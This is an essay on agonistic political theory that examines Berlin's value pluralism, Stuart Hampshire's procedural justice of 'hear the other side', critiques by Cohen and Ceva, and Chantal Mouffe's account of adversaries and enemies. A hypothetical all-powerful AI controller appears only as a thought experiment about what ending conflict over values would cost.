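# Agonistic political theory and the value of unresolved conflict over values

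## What agonistic theories hold and what they oppose

Agonism is a family of views in political theory that hold that conflict between opponents who accept each other's right to contend is a lasting and valuable part of politics. Chantal Mouffe, William Connolly, Bonnie Honig and James Tully gave it its present form, mostly as a theory of democracy and mostly in argument with philosophers who see agreement as the aim of political life.

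Agonistic theorists have in mind disputes like the one over abortion. Two citizens may agree on every fact of embryology and on how any proposed law would work, and still disagree about whether the law should protect the fetus or let a woman decide what happens in her own body. This is a value conflict, a clash over what is good or just that agreement on the facts would not remove. Such a clash can occur between people or within one person. Lowndes and Paxton (2018) report in *Can agonism be institutionalised?* that Mouffe uses the abortion example herself. She hopes that each side can come to see the other as entitled to defend its view, while both go on fighting over the law.

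Legislatures and courts settle disputes over values for a time, and the losers go back to arguing and campaigning. If such a dispute instead ended for good, either because everyone came to agree or because those who still disagreed could do nothing about it, many people would be glad to see the bitterness go, but would anything valuable be lost with it?

### The Greek contest

Agonism takes its name from *agon*, the Greek word for a contest or struggle. Modern theorists get much of their understanding of the word from Friedrich Nietzsche's early essay "Homer's Contest", which Norval (2014) summarises in *Agonistic Democracy*. Nietzsche took from the poet Hesiod the idea that Eris, the goddess of strife, is really two goddesses, one who drives people into wars of extermination and another who stirs them to compete and so develop their talents. On Nietzsche's reading, the Greeks set limits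 to this second kind of strife because competition needs a living opponent. Lowndes and Paxton, following Honig, give the example of ostracism, the practice of exiling a too dominant citizen to "keep the agon open".

Present-day theorists use the word "agon" in a milder sense than the Greeks did. *Agonism Reloaded* (Tambakaki, 2016) describes their agon as a "moderate, respectful and ongoing" contest that opens up democratic institutions without overthrowing them. Two parties that fight hard over taxation and accept the result of the vote are in an agon, whereas the conflict between two militias is antagonism because each denies the other any place in politics. Mouffe's theory depends on this difference between an adversary and an enemy.

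### Values that clash

Agonists commonly use value pluralism to explain why a conflict can continue after people agree on the facts. Value pluralism is the view that there are many real goods, that they can clash, and that no single measure ranks them all. Its best-known exponent was the Oxford historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who was not an agonist. In an address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988, Berlin gave familiar examples, such as one person who believes in always telling the truth and another who thinks the truth is sometimes too painful to tell. He also argued that rigorous justice leaves no room for mercy, and that liberty conflicts with equality because "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". A single person can feel drawn to both sides, and Berlin denied that one of the two values must then be false.

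The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin distinguishes incompatible values from incommensurable ones. Two values are incompatible when nobody can have both in full. They are incommensurable when no common measure establishes, in the abstract, how much of one is worth how much of the other, and no rule always puts one first. A judge can still choose well or badly between justice and mercy in a particular case, but something of real worth is lost either way. Philosophers still dispute what Berlin meant by incommensurability and whether the idea is coherent.

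Pluralism differs from relativism, the view that values are like tastes. If one person prefers coffee and another champagne, Berlin remarked, there is no more to be said. People can say much more about values, because they can understand why someone might live for an end they themselves reject, and they can criticise it. The range of such ends is wide but limited, because human beings have enough in common to recognise one another's aims as aims. Agonists need a similar assumption, since an opponent whose values were unintelligible could hardly take part in a contest over what is good.

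Berlin drew a cautious politics of trade-offs and compromise from the clash of values. He thought that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering, and that the best most societies can do is maintain a "precarious equilibrium" between competing claims. So a person can fully accept value pluralism and still want less conflict. Pluralism explains where value conflict comes from and why it lasts, but showing that the conflict benefits anyone takes a further argument.

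### The ideal of agreement

Berlin rejected what he called the "Platonic ideal", the view that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that the true answers are all compatible with one another. On this view, when two people disagree about values, at least one of them has made a mistake, just as when two clerks add up the same column of figures and get different totals.

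Plato, in *The Republic*, described the just person as inwardly at peace. Reason, spirit and appetite each do their own work, and the person binds them together like the high, low and middle notes of a scale. The just city has the same structure, with philosophers in the role of reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*, he believed that the conflicting interests of different parts of society could be harmonized, so that each part flourished and none did so at the others' expense. On this view, conflict is a sign that something has gone wrong.

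In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls assumed that free people will always hold different religions and philosophies, many of them reasonable. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, narrower than agreement about how to live, in which a Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist each accept the same basic principles of justice for reasons drawn from their own outlook. *Embracing Conflict*, a 2025 preprint on values in science by the philosopher Hernán Bobadilla, quotes Rawls's central idea that the state uses its power properly only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens "may reasonably be expected to endorse". This is a way of respecting people who disagree, and it also keeps some questions, such as whether to tolerate a minority religion, out of the reach of ordinary politics.

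The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas judged a decision's legitimacy by the kind of discussion that could lead to it, rather than by principles of justice laid down in advance. In an ideal discussion, everyone takes part on equal terms and may question both the topic and the rules of the discussion itself. No parliament meets these conditions, and Habermas did not expect one to. Bobadilla describes the ideal as a horizon, a standard for judging real debates. Later theorists in this line, who call themselves deliberative democrats, have loosened the model. They admit storytelling and rhetoric alongside formal argument, and they accept that many good discussions will end without consensus.

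Agonists think all these views share one error. Mouffe, in Electra's *agonistic democracy and populism*, complains that most liberal theorists admit a multiplicity of values but imagine that together these would make up "a harmonious and non-conflictual ensemble". This describes Plato fairly, though he was not a liberal. It fits Rawls only in part, because he expected moral and religious disputes to go on indefinitely and wanted agreement on the constitutional framework within which people conduct them. Agonists therefore disagree with Rawls largely about how far contest may reach, and in particular whether it may reach the framework itself. They disagree with Habermas about whether to measure politics by the agreement people would reach under perfect conditions.

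### What agonists share

Agonists differ a good deal, but in *Agonistic Democracy* (2013), Mark Wenman compared Mouffe, Connolly, Tully and Honig and found three commitments that all four hold in some form: what Wenman calls constitutive pluralism, a tragic outlook on life, and the belief that conflict can be valuable.

Everyone in this debate accepts that modern societies contain many values. Agonists add that people become who they are through their differences with others, which is why their pluralism is called constitutive. On this view, nobody arrives in politics with a finished identity and a fixed list of preferences. Agonists also deny that any standard above the contest can rank the contestants' values, so a political decision is justified only in its own setting. Bobadilla finds that they mix two reasons for valuing plurality. They think a democracy should value it for its own sake,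 and they also value it for the encounters it makes possible, which improve what democracies do. Neither is quite the same as valuing conflict, because a country could contain many ways of life that seldom collided.

The tragic view comes from Greek drama. Sophocles' Antigone must either leave her brother unburied or defy the ruler who has forbidden the burial, so she cannot honour both family and city. Agonists think political life is full of smaller dilemmas like hers. They hold that suffering and strife are part of living together, that no reform will end them, and that even the best decision leaves somebody with a real loss. This view could easily turn into fatalism, which the agonists Wenman discusses resist. They think people do not control the forces that shape their lives but keep some freedom to push back, and should use it with courage.

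The remaining commitment, that conflict can be valuable, is what separates agonists from writers who are merely gloomy about consensus. It depends on a particular picture of what the fight is about. Agonists see rival conceptions of the good where others may see good facing evil. Wenman lists four benefits, which Bobadilla sets out:

- People assert and develop their individuality when they meet opposition.
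- Individuals and groups win recognition and independence.
- Unheard voices get a hearing and imbalances of power come into the open, which advances equality.
- People sharpen their abilities and judgement, a benefit that goes by the name of perfectionism. Some present-day agonists distrust it as an aristocratic ideal.

Mouffe cautions against overstating such benefits, because a cheerful agonism leaves out how harsh politics can be. The list is also limited because all four items are things that conflict produces or is part of, so someone could accept them all and still think that conflict without them would be worthless.

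### Three claims about conflict

Defenders of agonism often move from the claim that conflict over values cannot be removed to the claim that it is not a defect, and then to the claim that it is good. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

The claim that conflict cannot be removed may be about values or about people. Berlin was talking about values when he called a world in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent". He thought that if justice and mercy never conflicted, the words would no longer refer to the justice and mercy we know. It does not follow that people will always disagree. Everyone in a country might come to prefer mercy to justice in every hard case. Some justice would still be lost each time, but nobody would dispute the choice. Berlin knew that people can live without such disputes. In his address in The New York Review of Books, he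 mentions those who accept a leader's word as unbreakable law, and he describes a society with universally accepted goals, where the only remaining problems are about means, "all soluble by technological methods". He objected that moral and spiritual imagination would have fallen silent in that society.

The claim that value conflict is not a defect means that its existence does not show that anybody has reasoned badly or that the society is badly run. This judgement does not follow from the claim that conflict is permanent. A follower of Plato could grant that every actual city will quarrel forever and still regard each quarrel as a failure. Value pluralism supports the judgement better. If liberty and equality are both real goods, two people who fight over how much of each to have may both be responding to something that matters.

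The claim that conflict is good is stronger than the claim that it is no defect. Two sisters who like different colours have no defect, but nobody would mourn if their tastes converged. An agonist who says the end of the abortion dispute would be a loss needs to show that this dispute is different, though not that it is permanent. Permanence would even make the defence a little pointless, because nobody has to protect something that cannot be lost. Berlin comes close to accepting that value conflict is ineradicable and no defect, but his practical advice was about how to soften it.

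### Kinds of good, and the case of an AI controller

Agonists who call conflict valuable may mean that it is an instrumental, final or constitutive good, and they do not always say which. The differences matter most when somebody proposes a substitute. An instrumental good is good because of what it produces. A visit to the dentist is an example, and patients would lose nothing by taking a pill instead if it protected their teeth equally well. A final good is good in its own right, apart from anything it produces; the enjoyment of a piece of music is a plausible example. A constitutive good is good as a necessary part of some larger good. Trust between friends is an example. A friendship that had lost all trust could not be kept up by other means, because trust is part of what friendship is.

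The question of what would be lost if conflict over values ended has usually been hypothetical, because rulers who tried to end it lacked the means. It becomes a sharper question with a more powerful ruler, such as an AI controller. Here, that term means a single AI system, or a single actor using one, with enough power to settle any dispute and enforce the result. Such a system or actor counts as a controller whether it is kind or cruel, and even if it leaves people free to argue, as long as it could end the argument whenever it chose.

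Someone who holds only that conflict cannot be removed has to say whether they mean conflict between values or between people. If they mean values, an AI controller could not stop liberty and equality from clashing, though it might still stop people from contesting the balance between them. If they mean people, the claim is a prediction, and a controller with enough power over what people believe or dare to say could prove it wrong. Someone who holds that conflict is not a defect can deny that ending it would repair anything, but does not yet have a reason to call its end a loss.

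Only the claim that conflict is good implies that ending it would be a loss, and how bad the loss would be depends on the kind of good. If conflict over abortion law is useful because it exposes neglected interests, a controller that found those interests by other means might replace it. If contest is part of political freedom, nothing could replace it, and citizens would lose some of their freedom however well the controller governed. If conflict is good for its own sake, its end would be a loss even in a society that was free and just in every other way.

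## Stuart Hampshire: justice as hearing the other side

Like the agonists, the English philosopher Stuart Hampshire expected conflict over values to last, but he wrote mainly about justice, while they write mostly about democracy. He thought people would never agree on what a just society looks like, but that people nearly everywhere know what it is to give a dispute a fair hearing. Hampshire (1996) built a theory of justice on that knowledge in *Justice Is Conflict*, two Harvard lectures that he later expanded into a book.

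Hampshire served in British intelligence during the Second World War and interrogated senior SS officers, including Ernst Kaltenbrunner. Abramovich (2019), in *Conflict or Avoiding Evil*, traces his political thought partly to what this work taught him about how readily people do evil. In the preface to his own book, quoted in Mark Lilla's review for The New York Review of Books, Hampshire describes himself as a democratic socialist who had long ago stopped looking for a moral theory to justify his politics. He wanted a kind of fairness that a socialist could ask of a conservative, or an atheist of a priest, without converting them first.

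### Plato's analogy turned round

The lectures open with a story from *The Republic*. Leontius, walking up to Athens from the port, sees corpses lying near the executioner. He wants to look, feels disgusted with himself, and covers his face. In the end he runs up to the bodies and curses his eyes. Plato thought that in a just soul and a just city, reason rules and such struggles end. Hampshire agrees that the soul and the city are alike, but denies that either will ever be harmonious.

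He also thinks Plato started from the wrong side of the comparison, the soul. Nobody can observe the soul's parts, and in Hampshire's view each philosopher divides it up to suit his politics. Hampshire therefore starts with institutions that historians and anthropologists can study. Nearly every society needs a way to judge between conflicting claims about property, status or belief. It needs a council, if only one that advises a king, to argue over choices such as war and peace. After a famine or a defeat, it needs an inquiry to compare explanations and decide who was responsible. All these bodies weigh opposing arguments about a question that somebody has to answer, and none is fair unless it follows the lawyers' maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". Hampshire credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with showing him how central the maxim is.

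Hampshire holds that private thinking is a copy of public argument. An advocate rehearses a case before court and learns to expect rebuttals. A child watches adults in the family contradict one another and reach decisions, and can soon carry on the same kind of exchange alone. Words such as "deliberating" and "judging" have both a public and a private use, and he thinks we understand the private use through the public one. We know what it means to ask whether a committee followed the proper procedure, and its minutes may settle the question. That is why we can ask the same about a private decision, even though nobody keeps minutes of one.

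Hampshire therefore models reason on a hearing about uncertain evidence, where two judges may each listen properly to both sides and still decide differently. Plato had modelled it on mathematical proof, in which everyone who reasons correctly reaches the same result. On Hampshire's view, all people can share a way of reasoning without ever agreeing. He contrasts reason in this sense with imagination, from which people get their stories, rituals, languages and ideals of how to live. Chess and arithmetic spread easily between countries, but nobody expects or wants Javanese music to sound like German music. Hampshire expects conceptions of the good to differ in the same way, because they too come largely from imagination.

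### Procedural and substantive justice

Procedural justice is fairness in how people hear and decide a dispute. Substantive justice is fairness in the outcome, such as who owns what or how heavily a court punishes theft. Hampshire holds that procedural justice has the same core everywhere, while ideas of substantive justice vary with people's conceptions of the good.

Hampshire gives an example from his childhood in 1920s England, when an employer who quarrelled with a domestic servant could refuse to write a reference, leaving the servant unable to find work. He recalls that most people saw no injustice in this at the time, though most would now. Such changes do not bring agreement about justice. Hampshire regarded poverty alongside great wealth as a serious injustice, but he expected conservatives to go on opposing him because they had their own conception of justice and stressed property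 rights.

Hampshire states two necessary conditions for a just procedure:

- Whoever decides must hear the contrary claims. A procedure that fails here is unjust always and everywhere, whatever anyone's conception of the good.
- An institution for adversary argument must exist, such as a parliament, a law court or an assembly, with rules that the parties recognise.

The first condition is universal, but the institutions that meet the second are accidents of history. Countries differ over who may speak, for how long, and what counts as winning. People also fight over these rules, as they do over wages or land, and Hampshire thinks they should settle those fights by the same maxim. He does not expect any existing procedure to be quite fair. Procedures are untidy products of old compromises, and people accept them partly because they are used to them.

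Hampshire compares a duel with an ambush to show what fairness of procedure adds. Either may leave a man dead over the same quarrel, but in a duel custom fixes the weapons and the distance, and neither man may have any advantage except his own skill and temperament. An ambush has no such rules and doesn't pretend to be fair. The poet Pushkin died in a duel and the playwright Marlowe in a tavern brawl, and Hampshire says that people have always felt the difference. A duel gives the loser an equal chance under rules he knew beforehand, though the result may be no better, since the man in the right may be the one who dies.

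Hampshire admits that the duel is only a partial analogy. Lilla, in The New York Review of Books, points out that Enlightenment liberals worked for a long time to abolish duelling because they thought inflated ideas of honour made citizens less capable of deliberation. A duel also meets only the second of Hampshire's conditions, and only loosely. It has an institution and rules, but nobody hears a claim, and the better shot wins even with the worse case. Duelling shows that people can tell a fair contest from a good result, but the case for hearing arguments has to come from courts and councils.

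### Why no final harmony will come

Hampshire thinks fair hearings will not bring people to agree, however many there are, because people define their ideals by what they reject. He borrows an old principle of logic, "all determination is negation", which means that to say what a thing is, one has to rule out what it is not. Some monks formed their ideal by rejecting the splendour and hierarchy of the Church. Some fundamentalists define their faith against secular and permissive morality, and liberals reject any final authority over how to live. If new ideals arise in this way, each is opposed to some other view from the start.

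Edyvane (2019), in *‘Richly Imaginative Barbarism’*, uses this point to separate Hampshire from Isaiah Berlin. On the usual reading of Berlin, people come into conflict because there are many values, whereas Hampshire thinks there are many values because people keep coming into conflict and inventing new ways to live. The difference affects what people can hope for. Berlin and the philosopher Bernard Williams could both imagine a future in which people had grown so used to variety that they hardly needed toleration. Hampshire's view rules out that future, because people who stopped rejecting one another's ways of life would have stopped using their imaginations.

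Edyvane concedes that the monks and the fundamentalists suit the thesis neatly, and he tests it on another of Hampshire's cases. A young man in an occupied country must choose between joining the resistance and staying to protect his family. Both lives appeal to him, and Edyvane argues that he will understand whichever he chooses partly through the one he turned down. This is plausible for a dramatic choice, but a mother's devotion to her child hardly seems to need a rival. Hampshire makes the claim only about "most influential conceptions of the good". He bases it on a wider picture, taken from the philosopher Spinoza, in which every person and group struggles to avoid absorption by others, and he describes this picture as speculation. His stronger evidence is that many nineteenth-century thinkers expected industry and science to bring all societies round to liberal values, and this has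 not happened. That is a good reason to expect conflict for a long time yet, but it doesn't establish a law of human nature.

Hampshire thinks conflict is permanent and has a place in a healthy life. He says a state of conflict is not "the sign of a vice, or a defect, or a malfunctioning", either in a society or in a person. Sometimes he goes further and treats conflict as an instrumental good. He told Sheehy in *Sir Stuart Hampshire*, a magazine interview from 2000, that "we are always and ought to be in conflict", because originality and the growth of civilisation depend on working out settlements between contrary impulses.

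His readers disagree about how far to take the remark. Abramovich takes him to mean that conflict is inescapable and not bad. Edyvane thinks Hampshire is warmer towards conflict than that and takes real pleasure in argument and negotiation, but that his fear of anarchy keeps him from celebrating conflict as such. Edyvane therefore declines to call Hampshire an agonist, and adds that most agonists would not base their case, as Hampshire does, on a universal account of human nature. Hampshire's idea that people define themselves by rejection does not show that conflict is a constitutive good, a necessary part of having any ideals at all, because a person needs no living opponent to reject a way of life that nobody follows any more.

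### Shabby and smart compromises

People who want one particular outcome often call the result of a fair political contest a shabby compromise. Hampshire replies that compromise is the normal condition of a person as well as of a society, and frequently the most desirable one. He also describes a better sort, which he calls a smart compromise, where both opposing forces stay at full strength and the tension between them remains vivid, as in a drawn bow. His example is a singer who combines complete technical control with complete spontaneity, and so performs less dully than one who settles for half of each.

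Hampshire offers no political example, and it is not obvious what one would look like. A federal constitution might qualify if it gave a national government and its regions real powers over the same matters, so that each kept testing the other. Splitting the difference over a tax rate would not, since both sides just get less of what they wanted. Hampshire doubts that people could live with such tension for long. Most of the time they look for some relief from it, and a fair procedure usually produces an ordinary settlement, a decision or arrangement that closes a dispute for a time. Every settlement also has a remainder, the claims and people it leaves unsatisfied or unheard.

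### "Remember 1689"

The grievance left by an old settlement can last for centuries. Hampshire imagines a Roman Catholic in Belfast who chalks "Remember 1689" on a wall to protest the Protestant order that dates from the reign of William III. A well-meaning liberal might answer that nobody can repair the past, so it would be fairer and more reasonable to start from the present. Hampshire thinks this answer is useless. The Catholic will reply that his community would no longer be the same community if it forgot 1689, so for him, being reasonable in the liberal's sense means giving up who he is.

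Hampshire takes the case no further, but his two conditions suggest how a hearing might go. Suppose the immediate dispute is whether a Protestant parade may pass along a Catholic street. The Catholics may argue that the parade celebrates their defeat, and the first condition entitles them to make that history central to their case. The Protestants may argue that they have always marched there and that the march is part of who they are. The tribunal has to hear both arguments in each side's own terms. It might then send the parade by another route this summer. Nobody would have changed their mind about 1689, and the losers could bring the matter back next year.

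The second condition is harder to meet in Belfast. Hampshire thinks institutions earn respect mainly through long use, but the man with the chalk may see the courts as a legacy of 1689 and respect them less because of their age. Hampshire could answer that the procedures are open to argument, and that trust in new ones can grow from case to case. He hoped for something similar in disarmament talks, with governments slowly building up a kind of case law and a rough sense of fairness. But it is a lot to ask people to accept the first few decisions before any trust exists.

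### Where the procedure gets its authority

A believer who regards every opposing view as wicked may ask why he should listen to any of them. Hampshire raises this problem himself. He cannot reply that fairness is good, because the believer's conception of the good has no place for it. He says that the authority of fair procedure lies in "the structure of practical reason itself", practical reason being the kind by which people decide what to do. He calls this a kind of transcendental argument, which means that it starts from something everyone already does and asks what they are committed to by doing it. In outline it runs as follows:

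1. Everyone weighs pros and cons when deciding what to do, whatever they believe, if only to stay safe or get their own way.
2. To weigh pros and cons is to give the case against a plan a hearing before choosing. People learn to do this from public argument and regard a decision as badly made if they skipped it.
3. A public dispute has the same structure, with different people speaking for the different sides.
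4. So the demand to hear the other side in public asks people to follow a rule that they already follow in private, and it does not depend on any conception of the good.

Even fanatics come under the argument, Hampshire told Sheehy, since they too have policies to weigh.

The fourth step is the weak one. A persecutor can carefully weigh the best way to silence a minority, consider the risks and consult his generals without ever giving the minority a hearing. Several philosophers judged that Hampshire's defence fails logically, and David Archard and John Haldane made versions of this criticism in reviews of the book. The blog post *Justice as Practical Reason* (2005) praises the book highly but calls the argument "suggestive but obscure" and too thinly stated to evaluate. Hampshire's reversal of Plato does not repair the argument. Even if people did learn to reason by watching public debates,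 that would not give them a duty to hear the other side, just as a child who learned to count by sharing out sweets has no duty to share whatever she counts.

The charge of bad logic might not have troubled Hampshire much. In an exchange of letters with Lilla after the review, he wrote that his argument was meant to be "coherent and persuasive", not conclusive. His defenders likewise say that he set out to persuade people and never claimed to prove them wrong. The political theorist John Horton has called the position a thin universalism, and on that reading part of the argument survives. Anyone who deliberates, not just an English lawyer, can understand the demand for a hearing, and anyone who listens to their own doubts but refuses to listen to an opponent owes some explanation of the difference. The persecutor may have one, for instance that heretics have no right to speak. Hampshire did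 not overrate the force of his appeal. He called rationality a bond between persons, "but not a very powerful bond", a phrase John Dunn quotes in *Just when you thought democratic socialism was buried, a theory of justice* (Times Higher Education, 2000).

Abramovich puts more weight on another argument, from Hampshire's earlier book *Innocence and Experience* (1989). People who disagree about the great goods still agree about the great evils, such as massacre, starvation, torture and enslavement. Hampshire thought that the unrestrained drive to dominate is their greatest source, so every party has a reason to accept minimal fair rules that keep any one of them from dominating the rest. The argument owes a lot to Thomas Hobbes, who built his politics on fear, and it does not depend on any likeness between minds and courts. But it works only on people who think they might lose. Hampshire admitted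 in his interview with Sheehy that he had no argument against a strong man who is confident of winning, and added only that most people are not like that and want protection.

### Those who will not listen and those nobody hears

Some people reject fair hearing in practice as well as in theory. Hampshire told Sheehy that there is "no argumentative answer" to a group that says "accept this or we shall kill you". He said that some groups care more about being on the right side than about justice, and he did not accuse them of a mistake in logic. He said that justice exists to prevent the violence that follows.

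In The New York Review of Books, Lilla raises a deeper objection, that Hampshire treats conflicts as disputes between conceptions of the good and leaves out the passions, including the passion for blood. He doubts that the killers in Rwanda or Algeria had formed a clear idea of justice and then considered how best to argue for it. He also warns that people who get used to conflict may come to resent its rules and reject them. Hampshire replied that fear is the dominant emotion in politics. That explains why people want protection, but it doesn't tell us how to deal with people whose anger is stronger than their fear.

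Habit may bind people to procedure more firmly than argument does. While working in the Foreign Office at the end of the war, Hampshire was amazed at how hard the Soviet negotiators fought over every point of procedure. He told Sheehy that they could not resist the game, although they cared nothing for the United Nations in a showdown. The story shows that people are easily drawn into a contest, but that it may do little to restrain them when the stakes are high.

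Another problem is that some people are willing to argue their case but no institution recognises them. Hampshire's first condition requires a hearing for contrary claims but does not specify whose claims count. He notes that slave-owning societies had their own rules about the fair treatment of slaves. A court in such a society could carefully hear both sides of a dispute between two owners while giving the slave no right to speak, and the procedure would be fair by local custom.

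Hampshire's remedy is moral imagination. Radical critics, helped by social unrest, bring new claims into the debate, and people begin to see misfortunes they had thought natural as political failures. He thinks slavery and the subordination of women came to be seen as injustices in this way. His account is reasonable as history, but it gives the excluded no standing until someone has forced the institution to notice them.

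In *Innocence and Experience*, Hampshire makes a stronger claim, which Joshua Cohen examines in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994). Hampshire names five practices as unjust in all circumstances: slavery, royal absolutism, unregulated factory labour, the denial of fair opportunities to women, and the unlimited accumulation of vast fortunes. He thought that they last only as long as people believe nothing can be done about them, and that once people debate them, nobody can find an adequate defence. Cohen objects that this does not follow from Hampshire's account of fair procedure, because if unrestricted majority rule is fair, a majority could vote for any of the five.

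### Cohen on procedure and substance

Cohen uses this gap to attack the division between procedural and substantive justice. Hampshire thought that people with different moralities could agree on fair procedures but not on fair outcomes. Cohen argues that either both kinds of agreement are possible or neither is, so people who can agree on a democratic procedure can also agree on some substantive rights, such as freedom of worship.

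Cohen imagines a country with several religions, where everyone may vote and speak and all citizens accept the democratic procedures. A constitutional amendment then passes that requires everyone to worship on Sunday, though objectors remain free to campaign for its repeal. Judged by procedure alone, nothing has gone wrong. But believers who hold that God commands worship on another day do not see this as a preference they can trade away, and Cohen doubts that they could consent in advance to a procedure that might produce such a law. A constitution that protected worship from the start would be more likely to win everyone's consent. Agreement on the procedure therefore depends partly on agreement about what the procedure may not decide.

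Cohen also argues that people insist on a hearing because their convictions give them strong reasons to speak and because they want public recognition as equals. Those interests extend beyond politics. For example, a person whose faith obliges her to speak on a public question may feel just as obliged to pray in a certain way at home.

Cohen wrote before the Harvard lectures, and one reply is that he criticized the wrong position. In the lectures Hampshire says that his argument is entirely general and that democracy is one form of government among others. Cohen draws many of his conclusions from the equality of democratic citizens, and these don't apply to a procedure that need not be democratic. The Sunday law example still applies, though, because a king's council could listen patiently to every objector and then impose the same law, and the objectors would have the same reason to refuse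 it. Hampshire can fairly say that people often respect a procedure while detesting its results, as he expected to do whenever his own side lost. Cohen accepts this but denies that it makes procedure the only fundamental value, and on that point his argument is stronger.

Edyvane suggests how Hampshire could accept this result. On his reading, Hampshire meant hearing the other side as a way to conduct a conflict, not to end it, and the aim is "civility within conflict". Citizens would then need a reason to keep arguing after each defeat rather than take up arms, but they would not have to agree beforehand on a procedure whose every result they could accept. This asks less of them than the consensus Cohen has in mind. A believer who loses a vote on school funding probably has such a reason, but a believer whose worship the law forbids may not.

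### Ceva's alternative foundation

The political philosopher Emanuela Ceva (2012) keeps Hampshire's maxim that each side should be heard, but argues in *Just interactions in value conflicts* that his own attempts to justify it fail. Ceva proposes to derive it instead from procedural equality, the idea that all parties to a conflict should have an equal chance to have a say. In a companion paper, *'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?*, Ceva argues that everyone in a conflict of values could be thought to endorse this idea, whatever else they believe.

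Ceva also asks what happens when both sides have spoken and still disagree, and distinguishes resolving a conflict from managing it. A hearing may do nothing to resolve a dispute over abortion, but it can still move the two sides from antagonism towards cooperation while the dispute goes on. Ceva's *La giustizia nei conflitti* (2017) uses the term interactive justice for the idea that the way the parties treat one another during a conflict can be just or unjust regardless of how the conflict ends. This idea fits the Belfast parade, where the losing side may care a great deal about whether anyone took them seriously.

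Procedural equality also deals better with the case of the slave. If every party must have an equal chance to speak, a court that refuses to hear him is unjust from the beginning, even before a radical critic objects. But equality is itself a moral idea, and people who believe in a natural hierarchy reject it. A priest who thinks that heretics deserve no voice could reject Ceva's foundation as easily as Hampshire's. Another article, *Justice, Conflict, and Adversary Argument*, seeks the foundation in a culture's existing political practices and applies the result to American public administration. This approach may well persuade people who already live with such practices, but it offers little to a society without them.

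### Two limits

Hampshire sets two limits to the theory. The first is that a fair procedure need not be democratic, since advisers who argue both sides of a question before a monarch can satisfy the maxim. He sees no merit in a bad policy merely because most people want it, and he values a democratic constitution mainly because it protects minorities and gets them a hearing. The monarch example is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that royal absolutism is always unjust. Perhaps a king's council can hear both sides fairly on whether to go to war, but absolutism is still unjust because the king's subjects have nowhere to bring a complaint against him. The maxim also does not specify who should preside, which leaves open whether an AI judge could satisfy it.

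The second limit is that fair procedure does not always come first. Hampshire says people generally accept that they may override it in exceptional circumstances to protect something essential, such as the preservation of life or the avoidance of widespread misery. He thinks it would be unjust for him and his allies to frustrate the properly established will of a majority unless the policy were "overwhelmingly evil and destructive". He does not say how to recognise such a policy, and opponents with different conceptions of the good will disagree about which policies qualify. The policy must be some way beyond ordinary injustice, because Hampshire counted poverty among the great evils and still expected to fight it by argument, under rules that often let the other side win.

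## Chantal Mouffe: turning enemies into adversaries

Hampshire had little to offer people whose opponents regard them as enemies with no right to a hearing. The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe starts from that situation. She thinks enmity can arise wherever people form groups, and that the main task of democratic politics is to let opponents fight without trying to destroy each other.

Mouffe developed the basis of this view with the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau in *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985). Both came out of the Marxist tradition, which expected class struggle to end in a reconciled society. They kept Marxism's focus on conflict but gave up the hope that it would end. They also denied that class conflict underlay all others, since movements over gender, race and the environment had struggles of their own.

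Mouffe's other main source is Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Schmitt thought politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project* (Jones, 2014) quotes a passage in which he describes the enemy as "the other, the stranger" and adds that no general rule or neutral third party can decide a conflict with the enemy. If this is right, Hampshire's tribunal is useless in the conflicts that matter most. Schmitt concluded that liberal democracy was doomed because it hoped to replace enmity with discussion and trade. Mouffe accepts much of his analysis but wants to preserve liberal democracy. In *For an Agonistic Pluralism* (2020), a reprint of the introduction to her 1993 book *The Return of the Political*, she describes her aim as thinking "with Schmitt, against Schmitt".

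### Why no consensus can include everyone

The clearest statement of the argument is in Mouffe's *Democratic Politics and Conflict*. It has four steps:

1. A collective identity needs a "them". People form a "we" by marking themselves off from others.
2. Any relation between "us" and "them" can become one between friend and enemy. This happens when people who had regarded others as merely different begin to see them as a threat to their identity or their existence.
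3. Every social order rests on power and shuts out alternatives. Things could have been arranged differently, and some people had the power to arrange them this way.
4. It follows that no consensus can include everyone. A "we" with no "them" is impossible, and so is an order that excludes nothing.

Mouffe takes the idea behind the first step from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. It is close to Hampshire's view that people define their ideals by what they reject. She thinks groups can define themselves against others without hating them. Danes and Swedes, for example, fought many wars and are now simply neighbours. But she thinks peaceful relations can always turn hostile, as they did between Serbs and Croats when Yugoslavia broke up.

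Mouffe calls this permanent possibility of antagonism "the political". She uses "politics" for the practices and institutions through which people try to create order despite it. A parliament belongs to politics, while the hostility that could break out between the groups it represents belongs to the political. In her view, politics can contain that hostility but never abolish it.

The third step introduces hegemony, which usually means the dominance of one state or class. Laclau and Mouffe use the word for how one arrangement of power comes to look like the natural order. Mouffe's favourite example is the period when parties of both left and right told European voters there was no alternative to global free markets. She thinks adopting them was a political choice, with winners and losers, that opponents could organise to reverse. She also denies that politicians simply represent interests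 people already have. Someone may come to think of herself as a worker, a taxpayer or a Catholic partly because a movement has persuaded her to see her life that way.

The argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "exclude". Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, points out that ending a deliberation always means making a decision that excludes other possibilities. But a country that decides to drive on the right excludes driving on the left without excluding any drivers. Her conclusion requires the stronger claim that every settlement excludes people, or at least leaves some of them with a real grievance. Value pluralism supports this claim for disputes like the one over abortion, in which any law will sacrifice something that some citizens regard as vital. It doesn't support the claim for every settlement, since hardly anyone now feels excluded by the abolition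 of slavery, though slaveholders once did.

Mouffe's claim about identity has the same weakness as Hampshire's version, since people can define themselves by rejecting something that has no living followers. Many supporters of European integration, for instance, have defined their project against Europe's past wars. Mouffe shows that people often need opponents to know who they are, and that this is dangerous, but she doesn't show that they always need them.

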